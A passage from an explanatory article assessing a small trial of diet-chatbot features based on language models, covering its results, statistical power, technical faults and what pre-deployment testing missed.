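| Fat | 0.5 | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Sodium | 1.1 | −9.1 | 7.5 |
| Sugar | 2.6 | −0.3 | −3.2 |
| Positive mood score | −0.1 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| Negative mood score | −0.1 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| Days of use per week | −0.9 | −0.6 | +0.2 |

No group did best throughout. Mood did not improve with counselling, which was meant to provide emotional support. Chatbot use fell in every group, and the number of messages per week dropped by more than half.

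Two differences were statistically significant. The counselling group improved more on carbohydrate than the rewording group, and it used the chatbot on more days than the rules-only group. But Li and colleagues made 33 comparisons between groups, and at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce between one and two significant results. The chatbot also offered counselling every Friday, which alone could explain the extra days.

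The participants' comments suggest why counselling did so little. Some liked its tone, but others called the advice generic or even counterproductive. One objected to a reply suggesting that snacking can give the body energy, which might encourage the habit the user wanted to break. The experts who labelled the training data had made the same complaint about many of the replies they marked as safe. The counselling model also had no access to the food diaries, so it could not connect a person's problem to what they had been eating.

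### What such a small trial can show

The trial does not show that language models cannot help people eat better. With 27 people in each of two groups, a single comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if the difference, in standard deviations, is at least

2.8 × √(2/27) ≈ 0.76.

That would be a large effect for a few weeks of messages. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 390 people per group. Li and colleagues measured people every week, which makes their analysis somewhat more sensitive than these figures suggest, but they could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

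Technical problems made a benefit even harder to detect. During the trial, the researchers discovered that they had trained the counselling model on only a small part of the safe replies, and they replaced the model in time for the fifth week. Eight of the 28 people who used it noticed an improvement. The chatbot also lost access to the food diaries for several days. In every group, many people reported that it misunderstood messages with typing errors or unexpected phrasing, a fault in the rule-based part that all three versions shared.

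The trial was also narrower than its title suggests, because every group had a working diet chatbot. It measured the effect of adding two language-model features, not the effect of having a chatbot at all. The researchers left out meal recommendations for safety reasons, although users wanted them, and considered a trial of an unrestricted chatbot too dangerous. Some participants complained that the system could do less than ChatGPT, which they could use for dietary advice at any time. A current model with access to the food diary would be a very different product from an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 without that access.

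The trial is good evidence for a narrower conclusion, that the tests before deployment measured the wrong things. Similarity to an expert's reply and a natural tone are weak predictors of whether someone will change what they eat, and high scores on both did not lead to a large benefit. A developer could learn more for less money by first running a scenario experiment like Bean and colleagues' with the intended users, including some answers known to be wrong and recording what people decide before and after seeing each answer. If users can't tell good advice from bad, the system needs more work before anyone pays for a trial with several hundred people.
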